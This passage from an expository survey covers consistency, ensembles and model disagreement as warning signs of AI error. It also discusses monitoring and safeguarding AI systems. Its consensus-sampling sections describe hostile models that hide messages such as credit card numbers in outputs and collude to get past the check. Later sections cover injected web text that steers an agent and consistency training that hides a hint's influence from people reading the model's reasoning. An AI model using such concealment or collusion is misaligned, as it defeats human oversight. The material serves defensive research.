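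Comparing single plans was also at least as informative as resampling. In one set of household tasks, ActProbe's AUROC was 0.70 on training tasks and 0.72 on new ones, compared with 0.67 and 0.71 for a version of FIPER. Random variation between plans seems to matter less in practice than one would expect from the argument for STAC, at least when a trained network processes the differences.

ActProbe did poorly on a real robot of a different type. It was correct in 11 of 24 trials, where a correct detector raised an alarm during a failure or raised no alarm during a success. Always raising an alarm or never raising one, whichever was correct more often, would have been correct in at least 12. Two competing detectors did worse than ActProbe, with one and five correct trials.

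### How early a warning comes

A fair comparison of early and late warnings has to remove the effect of run length, so Li and colleagues compared only the runs still in progress at each planning step. They used the same OpenVLA-OFT test with a distractor object, in which 51 of 500 runs failed.

For the first seven planning steps, paraphrase disagreement stayed at its weak AUROC of about 0.6, while temporal consistency was no better than chance. Temporal consistency became informative around step eight. By about step 12, temporal consistency and a detector that adds noise to the policy's internal activity had both overtaken paraphrase disagreement, reaching AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.79.

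This order makes sense because the first step has no earlier plan to compare against, and a pattern of inconsistency takes several more steps to emerge. By step 12, however, many successful runs are nearly over, and a warning that late leaves little time to prevent a failure. A monitor might compare responses to paraphrases at the start and check temporal consistency later, but querying four phrasings took about three times as long per step as querying one.

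The late figures come from only 85 to 175 remaining runs, and most of the successes among them were unusually slow. The comparison also used a weak form of temporal consistency. This policy carries out all eight planned actions before planning again, so its plans never overlap. The check could only compare the last action of one plan with the first action of the next. STAC could not run on this policy because it needs random plans. A robot that replans before finishing each plan would give a monitor more to compare.

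### Labels that flicker in video

A driving system labels the objects in each video frame. For an object with label yₜ in frame t, a flicker check can count two things:

- flips, the frames where yₜ ≠ yₜ₋₁
- returns, the frames where yₜ = yₜ₋₂ but yₜ ≠ yₜ₋₁

The count of returns leaves out one-time corrections. These counts are meant to detect behavior like the repeated relabeling before the Tempe crash.

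Both counts depend on recognizing that two frames show the same object. If the tracking software starts a new record whenever the label changes, every record contains one label and the check finds no flicker. The check should therefore match objects by position and speed, not by label. Grouping labels by their consequences also helps. A change from "car" to "van" hardly affects how the self-driving car should drive, while a change from "bicycle" to "unknown" may alter where the system expects the object to go.

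Many systems smooth their labels before using them, for example by taking the most common label in the last five frames. Suppose a classifier mislabels an object in a random 10% of frames, always with the same wrong label. The labels of two neighboring frames then differ with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, which is almost two flips per second at ten frames per second. The smoothed label flips only if the labels of the four frames that successive windows share are split two against two and the newest frame's label differs from that of the dropped frame. This has probability 12 × 0.1³ × 0.9³, or about 0.9%, which is one flip every 11 seconds.

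The smoothed label is wrong in only about 0.9% of frames, so smoothing helps the car's motion planner. But a monitor that receives only smoothed labels would measure the classifier as about 20 times steadier than it is.

Smoothing probabilities can hide even more. A common filter adds 20% of the newest probability to 80% of its previous output. If the raw probability keeps alternating between 0.2 and 0.8, the output settles into alternating between about 0.47 and 0.53. Over three steps, the output's movement is 0.013, compared with 1.08 for the raw probability, so the belief-movement test would find nothing unusual. The system would look steadily unsure when it is actually swinging between two confident and contradictory judgments.

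The filter can also hide correct changes. If its output starts at zero and the raw probability jumps to one, the output takes four frames to pass 0.5, so a child visible for only three frames between parked cars would never change the smoothed label. The monitor should therefore use the raw labels or probabilities, even if the rest of the system uses smoothed ones.

Real errors are rarely independent from frame to frame, because neighboring frames look alike. A mistake that lasts 30 frames causes only two flips, one at each end, and passes through a five-frame filter almost unchanged.

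## Disagreement between separately trained models

Resampling, rewording and rechecking all query a single trained model, so they can miss a mistake that this model makes every time but a separately trained model might not. Training data determine how a model behaves on familiar inputs, but its behavior elsewhere depends partly on chance, such as its random starting weights. For example, the curves y = x and y = x³ both pass through (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), but at x = 3 the first gives 3 and the second gives 27. Querying the first curve repeatedly at x = 3 would always give 3, while comparing it with the second shows that the three shared points don't determine the answer.

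### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, turned this idea into a simple method:

1. Train several neural networks, five by default, on the same data. Each starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different order.
2. Give a new input to all of them.
3. Average their predicted probabilities and use the entropy of the average as the measure of uncertainty.

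An older way to make the networks differ is to train each on its own random sample of the data. This made the results worse, perhaps because each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

The entropy of the average has two parts. For M networks with predictions pₘ and average p̄,

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄)

The first term is the average uncertainty of the individual networks. The second is their disagreement, where KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far each network's probabilities are from the average. If two networks both give "vehicle" a probability of 0.5, the entropy of their average is 0.69 and the disagreement is zero. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the entropy is still 0.69, but 0.64 of it is disagreement. Networks should tend to be uncertain in the same way about a blurred image and to disagree about an unfamiliar object, so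 an ensemble can help to distinguish ambiguity from missing knowledge.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks to recognize handwritten digits and then tested them on letters. As they added networks to the ensemble, the entropy of its predictions, a measure of uncertainty, rose quickly on letters but stayed low on new digits. Dropout, which takes less compute and imitates an ensemble by randomly switching off parts of one network, still gave very confident predictions for some letters. The networks in the ensemble agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. Separately trained networks can therefore agree on an unfamiliar input if it resembles something they were all trained to recognize.

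On the ImageNet benchmark, the ensemble's error rate was 22.2% with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten, so most of the gain came from the first five. Training and running five networks takes about five times as much compute as one. Researchers can rarely afford this for large language models, so they usually compare models that different companies have already trained.

### Robots that hand over control when their networks disagree

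Robot learning was an early use of ensembles as a warning. A robot that learns by imitating an expert sees only the situations that the expert gets into. It learns more if it sometimes acts for itself while the expert supplies the right action for each new situation, but it may then crash. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, let the robot act only if

‖ā − a*‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ

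Here ā is the average action that the ensemble proposes, a* is the expert's action, σ² is the variance among the proposals, and τ and χ are thresholds. If either condition fails, the expert acts.

The variance condition rests on the assumption that experts avoid danger, so a situation unlike any in their demonstrations is more likely to be close to a failure. Disagreement between the networks is a sign that the situation is unfamiliar. The robot's action can match the expert's by chance in a situation the robot has never learned to handle, so comparing the two actions is not enough. In simulated control tasks, the variance condition alone produced a better-trained robot than the comparison alone, for the same loss of safety during training. A robot working without an expert can still check the variance condition, but not the comparison. Later methods such as *CubeDAgger* (2025) build on the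 same pair of thresholds.

Familiar situations can be dangerous too. A feeding robot may have moved a spoon toward someone's mouth thousands of times, and its networks may agree closely on how to do it, but a small error could still hurt the person. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds a network that estimates the robot's chance of completing the task. The robot hands control to a person if either the disagreement or the estimated risk of failure exceeds its threshold. It takes control back only when its proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is below the median of its past states. This stricter condition prevents rapid switching.

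The person sets both thresholds by choosing a budget, the share of time steps at which the robot may ask for help. The thresholds therefore reflect how much time the person has rather than how dangerous the situation is. With a budget of 10%, each threshold is the level that 10% of the robot's past states exceeded. Between 10% and 20% of those states would then have triggered a request, depending on how often the two warnings coincide.

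In one study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. With ThriftyDAgger, robot performance was 80% higher and human performance 58% higher than with the next best method. These figures compare complete systems, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from monitoring disagreement.

### How many independent opinions a group is worth

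Agreement among several models is strong evidence only if their errors are largely independent. Suppose that N models each estimate a number, that their errors average zero and have variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

σ² · (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

With independent errors it would be σ²/N, so the group is worth

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

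independent models. For ten models with a correlation of 0.5, this is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more models helps little, because N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation between errors | 3 models | 10 models | 30 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The formula comes from survey statistics, where it accounts for respondents who resemble one another. It applies to averages and is only a rough guide to votes.

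Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how strongly errors correlate within and between 15 models on 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They expressed errors in powers of ten. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty such answers are worth 1.10 independent ones. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.591, so thirty are worth 1.65. Using different models therefore helps, but far less than their number suggests. One reason is that all 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones.

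Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of one of these models. However, none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. All the models were fairly small and had their reasoning modes switched off, so the correlations may differ for leading models. The same two researchers report in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) that a mixed team of five small models beat all its members on numerical estimates. On tasks where the team had to agree on one right answer, such as mathematics problems, mixed teams did no better than their strongest member.

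Models should also answer before they see one another's answers. When copies of one model discussed their estimates for three rounds, the spread of their answers fell by 93%, but their shared error barely changed. Agreement after discussion is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between answers given separately.

### Models that make the same mistakes

The largest study of shared mistakes among language models is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. With 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. With 349 models on another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

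Some of the excess probably arises because some wrong options are more plausible than others, which would affect even unrelated models. But shared errors make a second model less useful as a check, whatever their cause. On the four-option questions, comparing two models would have missed the error in 60% of the cases where both were wrong.

Models' mistakes were more similar when the models came from the same company or shared an architecture. Accurate models' mistakes were also more similar than those of weak models, even after controlling for company. Pairing the two best models from different companies is therefore less of a safeguard than it seems, although accurate models are also wrong together less often. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, despite having no publicly known connection.

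Shared mistakes also distort evaluations. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the less accurate models were overrated, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. Similarly, a second model that reviews an agent's actions may approve a wrong action because it makes the same mistake as the agent.

Shared errors persist in newer models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the most common answer was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

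Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's weak result to correlated errors. The models' unequal accuracy probably contributed too, since the weakest model was right on only 57.7% of the questions and its vote counted as much as Gemini's. The vote did beat the models' average accuracy of about 75%.

The same data suggest that agreement is more useful for deciding when to abstain, as it was with repeated runs of one agent. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five. A system that answered only when all 15 agreed would have answered at most 100 questions and been right on at least 95% of them. But Gemini alone gave 276 right answers and 29 wrong ones, so the rule would have withheld 181 right answers to avoid 24 to 29 errors. Models in a panel without the weak ones would agree more often, and their disagreements could still reveal some wrong answers that one model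 repeats on every sample.

Choosing models from different companies does not ensure that they differ much. When Manrique and colleagues grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer, Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This measure counts matching right answers, so accurate models look similar partly because both are often right.

### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) compares the probabilities that several models assign to the same output, whereas the methods above compare finished answers or actions. The method is meant to guard against harm that nobody can find by inspecting the output, such as a message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. If one model has hidden a message, the output will typically be far more probable under that model than under the others.

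The algorithm takes k models and a maximum number of rounds, R. It assumes that at least s of the models are safe, but does not require anyone to identify which ones.

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each model gives to y.
3. Return y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all k.
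4. If the algorithm rejects y, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

Suppose k = 3 and s = 2. If the models assign probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 to an output, the algorithm accepts it with probability 0.025 / 0.03, or 83%. If they assign 0.001, 0.001 and 0.298 to a second output, the algorithm accepts it with probability 0.001 / 0.1, or 1%. Nearly all the support for the second output comes from one model, which could be the unsafe one.

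Let U be any set of unsafe outputs and call a model's chance of producing one its risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that

P(the algorithm returns an output in U) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models)

To prove the bound, let f(y) be the average of all k probabilities for y, and g(y) the average of the s lowest. Each round draws y with probability f(y) and accepts it with probability g(y) / f(y), so it returns y with probability g(y). The average of the s lowest values cannot exceed the average over any s models, including the s safest. Summing g(y) over all unsafe outputs then shows that one round returns an unsafe output with a probability no higher than the average risk of the s safest models. There are at most R rounds, so the total probability is at most R times that average risk.

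If the safe models each have a risk of one in a million and R is 10, the algorithm's risk is at most one in 100,000, whatever the other models do. Nobody has to define U or recognize an unsafe output. The guarantee fails if fewer than s models are safe, and it applies to one request at a time, so the risk can add up over many requests.

### Why consensus sampling often abstains

Each round returns some output with probability Z, the sum of g(y) over all possible outputs. The algorithm therefore abstains after R rounds with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. If Z is 0.1, it abstains 35% of the time with ten rounds, and it takes 44 rounds to bring this below 1%.

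With k = 2 and s = 1, Z is the overlap between the two models, the sum over all outputs of the lower of the two probabilities. For long texts, the overlap can be tiny even if both models are harmless. Suppose writing a text involves a series of independent two-way choices, such as whether to use a contraction. One model gives each option a probability of 50%, and the other gives one option 60% and the other 40%. The overlap is 0.9 for a single choice, but about 0.3 for 100 choices and 0.001 for 1,000. With 1,000 choices, the algorithm would need about 500 rounds to have an even chance of answering, which would also multiply the risk bound by 500.

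The algorithm compares exact outputs, not meanings, so differences in style count as much as differences in substance. This matters less when an agent chooses among a few actions. Suppose three models give "send the email" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and otherwise choose "hold it". With s = 2, g is 0.45 for sending and 0.15 for holding, so Z is 0.6 and the algorithm abstains only 6% of the time after three rounds. When it does answer, it sends the email three times out of four. But the risk bound guarantees little here unless the safe models almost never choose the unsafe action.

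For longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues suggest increasing the overlap. For example, large models could supply short hints to a small trusted model, which would write the text. The researchers leave this mostly to future work.

### Hostile members

A hostile model can make the algorithm abstain by giving almost zero probability to everything the other models are likely to produce. If s is 1, one such model is enough, because the acceptance rule then depends only on the lowest probability. The hostile model's own outputs are also rejected if the other models give them very low probability. In general, s hostile models can force the algorithm to abstain by making all of the s lowest probabilities zero. If more than half of the models are safe and s equals the number of safe models, the average of the s lowest probabilities always includes at least one from a safe model. The algorithm can then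 still answer, provided that the safe models' outputs overlap.

Kalai and colleagues ran an image experiment with three sources, one of them hostile. The hostile source hid a credit card number in each of its images and gave zero probability to anything else. The other two sources were the same ordinary image model. If all three had been ordinary, Z would have been 1, but the hostile source reduced it to about 0.5. Over 30 prompts, the algorithm abstained 37% of the time with one round and never with four, and it never returned an image with a hidden number. Two copies of one model overlap perfectly, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often the algorithm would abstain with separately trained models.

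*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) points out that hostile models can also lower the chance that the algorithm accepts safe answers by giving those answers very low probabilities. The risk bound still holds, but the algorithm abstains more often, and a larger share of the answers it does give may be unsafe.

The paper proposes a variant called Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. It stores every rejected output with its acceptance probability. After R rejections, it shortlists up to s outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities. It adds up the k − s highest probabilities the models gave each shortlisted output, then returns the output with the largest total.

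The price is a weaker guarantee. The bound on the risk becomes

R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ_U

where ρ_U is the chance that the final step returns an unsafe output. The paper treats the second term as negligible because (1 − Z)ᴿ shrinks as R grows, but this takes many rounds if Z is small. With Z = 0.001 and R = 100, the final step would decide 90% of the answers, and nothing in the bound limits how often it picks an unsafe one. It may even favor a hostile model. If R is no greater than s, the shortlist contains every rejected output. A hostile model that gave its own output a probability close to 1 would then probably win, since an ordinary long text has a very low probability under any honest model.

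The paper reports simulations of both algorithms. The safe models were based on the output probabilities of three Qwen models, and the hostile models used altered versions of these probabilities. In both settings below, fewer than half of the models were hostile.

| Algorithm and setting | Answer from a safe model | Answer from a hostile model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling, no collusion | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
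| Reliable Consensus Sampling, no collusion | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, hostile models collude | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Reliable Consensus Sampling, hostile models collude | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

Reliable Consensus Sampling answered every request, and a smaller share of its answers came from hostile models than with the original algorithm. The share fell from 28% to 17% without collusion and from 91% to 32% with collusion. But because the method never abstained, roughly twice as many requests got an answer from a hostile model. Not every such answer is harmful, so these figures do not measure actual harm. Still, someone who can leave a request unanswered but can't risk a hidden backdoor in their code would probably be better off with the original algorithm.

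## Wrong answers that never change

The main objection to using instability as a warning is that stable answers can be wrong too. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, an agent that watches only for instability will act on it as readily as on a correct one. Mehta found dozens of such cases among the hard questions in his study.

### Errors that repeat on every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, count a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the greedy answer. They gave several error detectors two tests of equal size. In one, all the wrong answers varied between samples, and in the other, all of them were self-consistent. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions:

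| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of ten samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's own probability that its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a classifier trained on a second model's activity | 0.94 | 0.87 |

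The semantic entropy result follows almost directly from the definition of repeated errors. The second test includes only errors on which 15 samples agreed, but it does not filter the right answers this way. If all the repeated errors had zero entropy and 8% of the right answers had some, the AUROC would be 0.92 / 2 = 0.46. The drops for the other detectors are more informative because the definition does not guarantee them. They suggest that repeated errors resemble right answers even in the model's internal activity.

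Semantic entropy is poor at detecting wrong answers that reflect common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. The mean entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones. Five samples that all differed in meaning would have an entropy of 1.61, so the model's answers were nearly always consistent, whether right or wrong.

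Larger models do not seem to make fewer repeated errors. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that varying errors became much rarer with size, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Suppose a small model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, with 12 errors that vary and eight that repeat, and a larger model makes only two varying errors but still makes eight repeated ones. The larger model makes half as many errors, but instability can reveal at most 20% of them, down from 60%. All nine models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

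Consistency is also a poor basis for choosing between models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared models' accuracy with how consistently they answered paraphrased questions. The correlation was 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters but −0.51 among smaller ones, some of which kept repeating wrong answers. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that more self-consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had identified, after controlling for benchmark performance.

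### Having a second model read the answer

The last row of the first table shows the remedy Tan and colleagues propose, which they call a cross-model probe. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input.

1. The original model answers the question, and a probe trained on its internal activity gives an error score s₁.
2. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the answer without writing anything.
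3. Another probe, trained on the verifier's internal activity, gives an error score s₂.
4. The final score is (1 − λ)·s₁ + λ·s₂, where the researchers choose the weight λ on a separate set of questions.

Across four models and two sets of questions, adding the verifier raised the AUROC on repeated errors by 0.01 to 0.08. When the researchers trained the probes on one set and tested them on the other, the gain was 0.05 to 0.10.

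Part of the gain comes from using a stronger model. For answers by Qwen2.5 7B, the original probe scored 0.825, and a probe on the much larger Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.869 by itself. The best value of λ was 1, which gives no weight to the original model's activity. A different model can also help without being stronger. A probe on the small Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.813 alone, but combining it with the original probe gave 0.845.

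The verifier needs only one pass over the answer, so this takes much less computation than drawing ten samples. But it requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong and several thousand internal values from the verifier, which companies rarely reveal. An agent built on a commercial model could still use an openly available verifier and set λ to 1.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

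Tan and colleagues did not determine what causes repeated errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether the written reasoning that many models now produce before answering contributes to them. Qwen3 models have a setting that turns reasoning on or off, so Althoubi could compare the same model's answers with and without reasoning. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem from models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on five benchmarks.

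The collision index is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random from the samples, are identical. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, then

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose three of eight samples give the right answer. If the five wrong answers split 2, 1, 1 and 1, then C = 2/20 = 0.1, and the right answer wins the vote by three to two. If they split 4 and 1, then C = 12/20 = 0.6, and a wrong answer wins by four to three. With the same share of right samples, the vote succeeds here only when the errors are scattered.

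Turning reasoning on raised the average collision index in all ten comparisons. The results for the smaller model were:

| Benchmark | Collision index, reasoning on | Reasoning off | Problems with at most 3 of 8 samples right, reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (open answers) | 0.51 | 0.38 | 3.4% | 11.4% |
| AIME (open answers) | 0.26 | 0.14 | 17.0% | 79.8% |
| AMC (open answers) | 0.25 | 0.22 | 6.0% | 30.5% |
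| GPQA-Diamond (4 options) | 0.77 | 0.65 | 33.9% | 47.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 15.0% | 21.4% |

The models got fewer problems wrong with reasoning on, so the averages with and without reasoning cover different sets of problems. To correct for this, Althoubi compared only the problems on which the model made at least two errors in each setting. Reasoning still raised the index in all nine comparisons that had enough problems left. Many of the individual differences are within the margin of error, so the evidence is mainly that all nine are in the same direction.

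A model's independent samples can agree on a wrong answer because the model tends to favor one wrong answer to that question. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, estimated these preferences from some runs and used them to simulate independent samples. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement among GPT-4.1's wrong answers on multiple-choice science questions, and 59% to 78% on open-ended mathematics. For five openly available models, it reproduced essentially all of the agreement. When a fixed preference is the cause, drawing more samples only gives a more precise estimate of that preference.

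### Why this did not make voting worse overall

Reasoning also has an opposite effect, shown in the last two columns of the table, because it reduces the share of problems where fewer than half the samples are right. The way errors scatter matters mostly on these problems, since a right answer with a majority wins however the errors scatter. Averaged over the ten comparisons, they made up 36.9% of problems with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on.

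On MATH-500, Althoubi found that voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of single-sample errors, both for four reasoning models and for four others, so the reasoning models showed no net penalty. When only one to three of the eight samples were right, voting produced the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. This difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance.

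However, agreement is useful as a warning only to the extent that it separates right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC, which measures this, was slightly lower with reasoning on for both Qwen3 models, by about 0.02 and 0.03 on MATH-500 and by 0.06 on the other benchmarks combined. So an agent that reasons before acting will probably make fewer mistakes, but a smaller share of them may show up as low agreement.

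### Weighting votes by confidence

Althoubi tested whether giving confident samples more weight improves on a plain majority vote. The tests covered seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, 280 comparisons in all. Six methods used one signal each, such as output length or the probability of the answer, and the seventh used a trained combination of all six. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 280 beat the plain vote. Without the correction, only five passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance.

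When all eight samples give the same wrong answer, no choice of weights can change the outcome. Weighting changed the result in only 1,010 of 65,576 decisions (1.5%). The weighted vote was right in 56.3% of those, so weighting would have added less than one percentage point of accuracy even if the plain vote had been wrong in all of them.

The signals were also unreliable. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the trained combination of signals treated a high probability for the answer's tokens as a sign of correctness with reasoning off, but as a sign of error with reasoning on. A reasoning model has usually settled on an answer before writing it, so the probability may show only how firmly it has settled.

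These results don't contradict those of Iwase and colleagues, whose weighted vote mainly used fewer tokens to reach the accuracy of an ordinary vote. Their weights also came from regenerating the end of each chain, which provides new information, while Althoubi's came from outputs the models had already produced.

### How often two models repeat the same error

The cross-model probe relies on the observation that one model's repeated errors seldom carry over to another. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. This seems hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' finding that two models choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong.

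Most of the gap probably comes from what the two studies counted. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and they compared one answer from each. A question counted toward the 9.6% only if the second model gave the same wrong answer as the first on every sample. Suppose the first model repeats an error on 100 questions. The second might be wrong on 40 of them, give the same wrong answer as the first on 24 of those 40 (60%), and repeat it on every sample for 40% of those 24. That makes 9.6 questions out of 100, even though the models agree 60% of the time when both are wrong.

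The answer format matters too. The 60% comes from four-option questions, while Tan and colleagues used free-text answers, which can be wrong in far more ways. Similarly, in Althoubi's figures, a single model's wrong answers matched each other about three times as often on the four-option benchmark as on AIME.

Llama 3.1 70B also has five times as many parameters as the Qwen model and comes from a different company. The 9.6% figure describes only this pair, whereas Kim and colleagues tested hundreds of models.

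A second model therefore has a good chance of exposing a repeated error when an agent writes an open-ended answer. An agent that chooses among a few actions is closer to the multiple-choice case, where the chance is lower.

### Hostile text that every sample reads

Someone who can give a model text to read can also cause stable errors. For example, a stranger may write a web page or an email to influence an agent that reads it. The agent's samples all start from this text and are independent only in their random choice of tokens, so anything in the text that favors one answer favors it in every sample.

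*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta et al., 2026) describes a model that picks a particular wrong option in 5% of samples normally and in 40% when the prompt contains a cue favoring it. With two possible answers, the entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.67, so the manipulation shows up as instability. If a more persuasive text raised the share to 99%, the entropy would fall to 0.06, lower than before the manipulation, and ten samples would all give the attacker's answer about 90% of the time. A check for instability can therefore miss an attack that almost always succeeds, even if it catches a weaker one.

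An agent can test a suspect text by asking the same question once with the text and once without it. If the judgment changes, it depends on that text. This is a better test than rewording the user's question or asking a second model that reads the same page, because both leave any hostile text in place. A change doesn't prove manipulation, since an honest web page should also change an agent's mind, but the agent then knows which source to check. The test is harder when the influence is spread through a document the agent needs, because there is no separate passage to remove.

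### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can also train a model to be more consistent. Whether this removes errors or only hides them depends on what the training rewards.

One method uses majority votes in place of known answers. For each question, the model draws many samples, and training rewards those that match the most common answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that each round pushes the probability p of the leading answer toward

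p′ = p·w / (p·w + 1 − p)

where w is greater than 1 and depends on how far the training lets the model move. If w is 3 and a wrong answer leads with a probability of 0.4, three full rounds raise it to 0.67, 0.86 and 0.95. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right. When He and colleagues trained a small model on 25 problems one at a time, using a related reward for confidence, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, it just became surer of its original answer.

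Flips also lose their value as a warning during such training. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked how often the majority answer changed from one training step to the next. For a small Llama model on MATH-500, the right answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while flips were frequent, but in only 3.3% once they had stopped. The damage was mostly in weaker models. By the study's count, this Llama model got worse on 53.8% of the problems, compared with 0.8% for Qwen3 4B. The Llama model's overall accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so the losses were not visible in the average.

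Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *The Race Is Decided Early!* that when two answers start out close, random variation in the first few votes largely decides which one wins. In one simulated example, the initial runner-up won 30% of the time. Two copies of a model could therefore each become perfectly consistent and still contradict each other. Once an answer had reached a probability of 95%, no other answer overtook it on any of the 1,792 questions in the experiments that continued past that point.

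Majority-vote training can still correct some errors. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out that each update combines many questions. If the wrong votes push the model in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, while the right votes add up. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 hard problems that were not in the training data. After training, it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

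Most of the improvement still came from single answers matching the vote more often. On MATH-500, the accuracy of one sample rose by 23.7 percentage points, while the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose by only 2.6. Training on true answers raised the vote's accuracy by 9.9 points.

Errors also fail to cancel when they share a direction. Wilson and colleagues deliberately made about 20% of the rewards wrong. The expected update still pointed the right way when they chose these rewards at random, but its cosine similarity to the correct update fell to 0.29 (1 means the same direction) when they used a rule based on response length. Widely shared misconceptions would probably also push errors in one direction, so this training seems least likely to fix the errors that other models also make. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives more weight to answers that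 pass an outside check, which adds evidence beyond the model's own votes.

A second approach trains the model to respond alike to inputs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as a hint about which answer the user prefers. If the model answers correctly without the hint and wrongly with it, teaching it to give its original answer in both cases removes a real cause of error. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan et al., 2025) reports that such training makes models more robust to misleading cues. But the training uses the answer without the hint as its target, so any fault in that answer carries over. According to Imran and colleagues, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) showed that the training can worsen harmful tendencies that a model already has.

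The training can also hide a hint's influence without fully removing it. The standard method teaches the model to reproduce the whole response it gave without the hint, and that response never mentions the hint. Imran and colleagues found that when a hint still changed the answer after such training, the two models they tested mentioned it less often than before. A person reading the model's reasoning would then be less likely to notice the hint's influence.

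Their alternative bases the reward only on how often the model follows the hint. In the example with rates of 40% and 5%, a response that follows the hint gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't gets +0.35 × 0.4 = +0.14, regardless of what the reasoning mentions. This reduced hint-following about as much, or more, on new kinds of hints, and the models mostly kept mentioning the hints.

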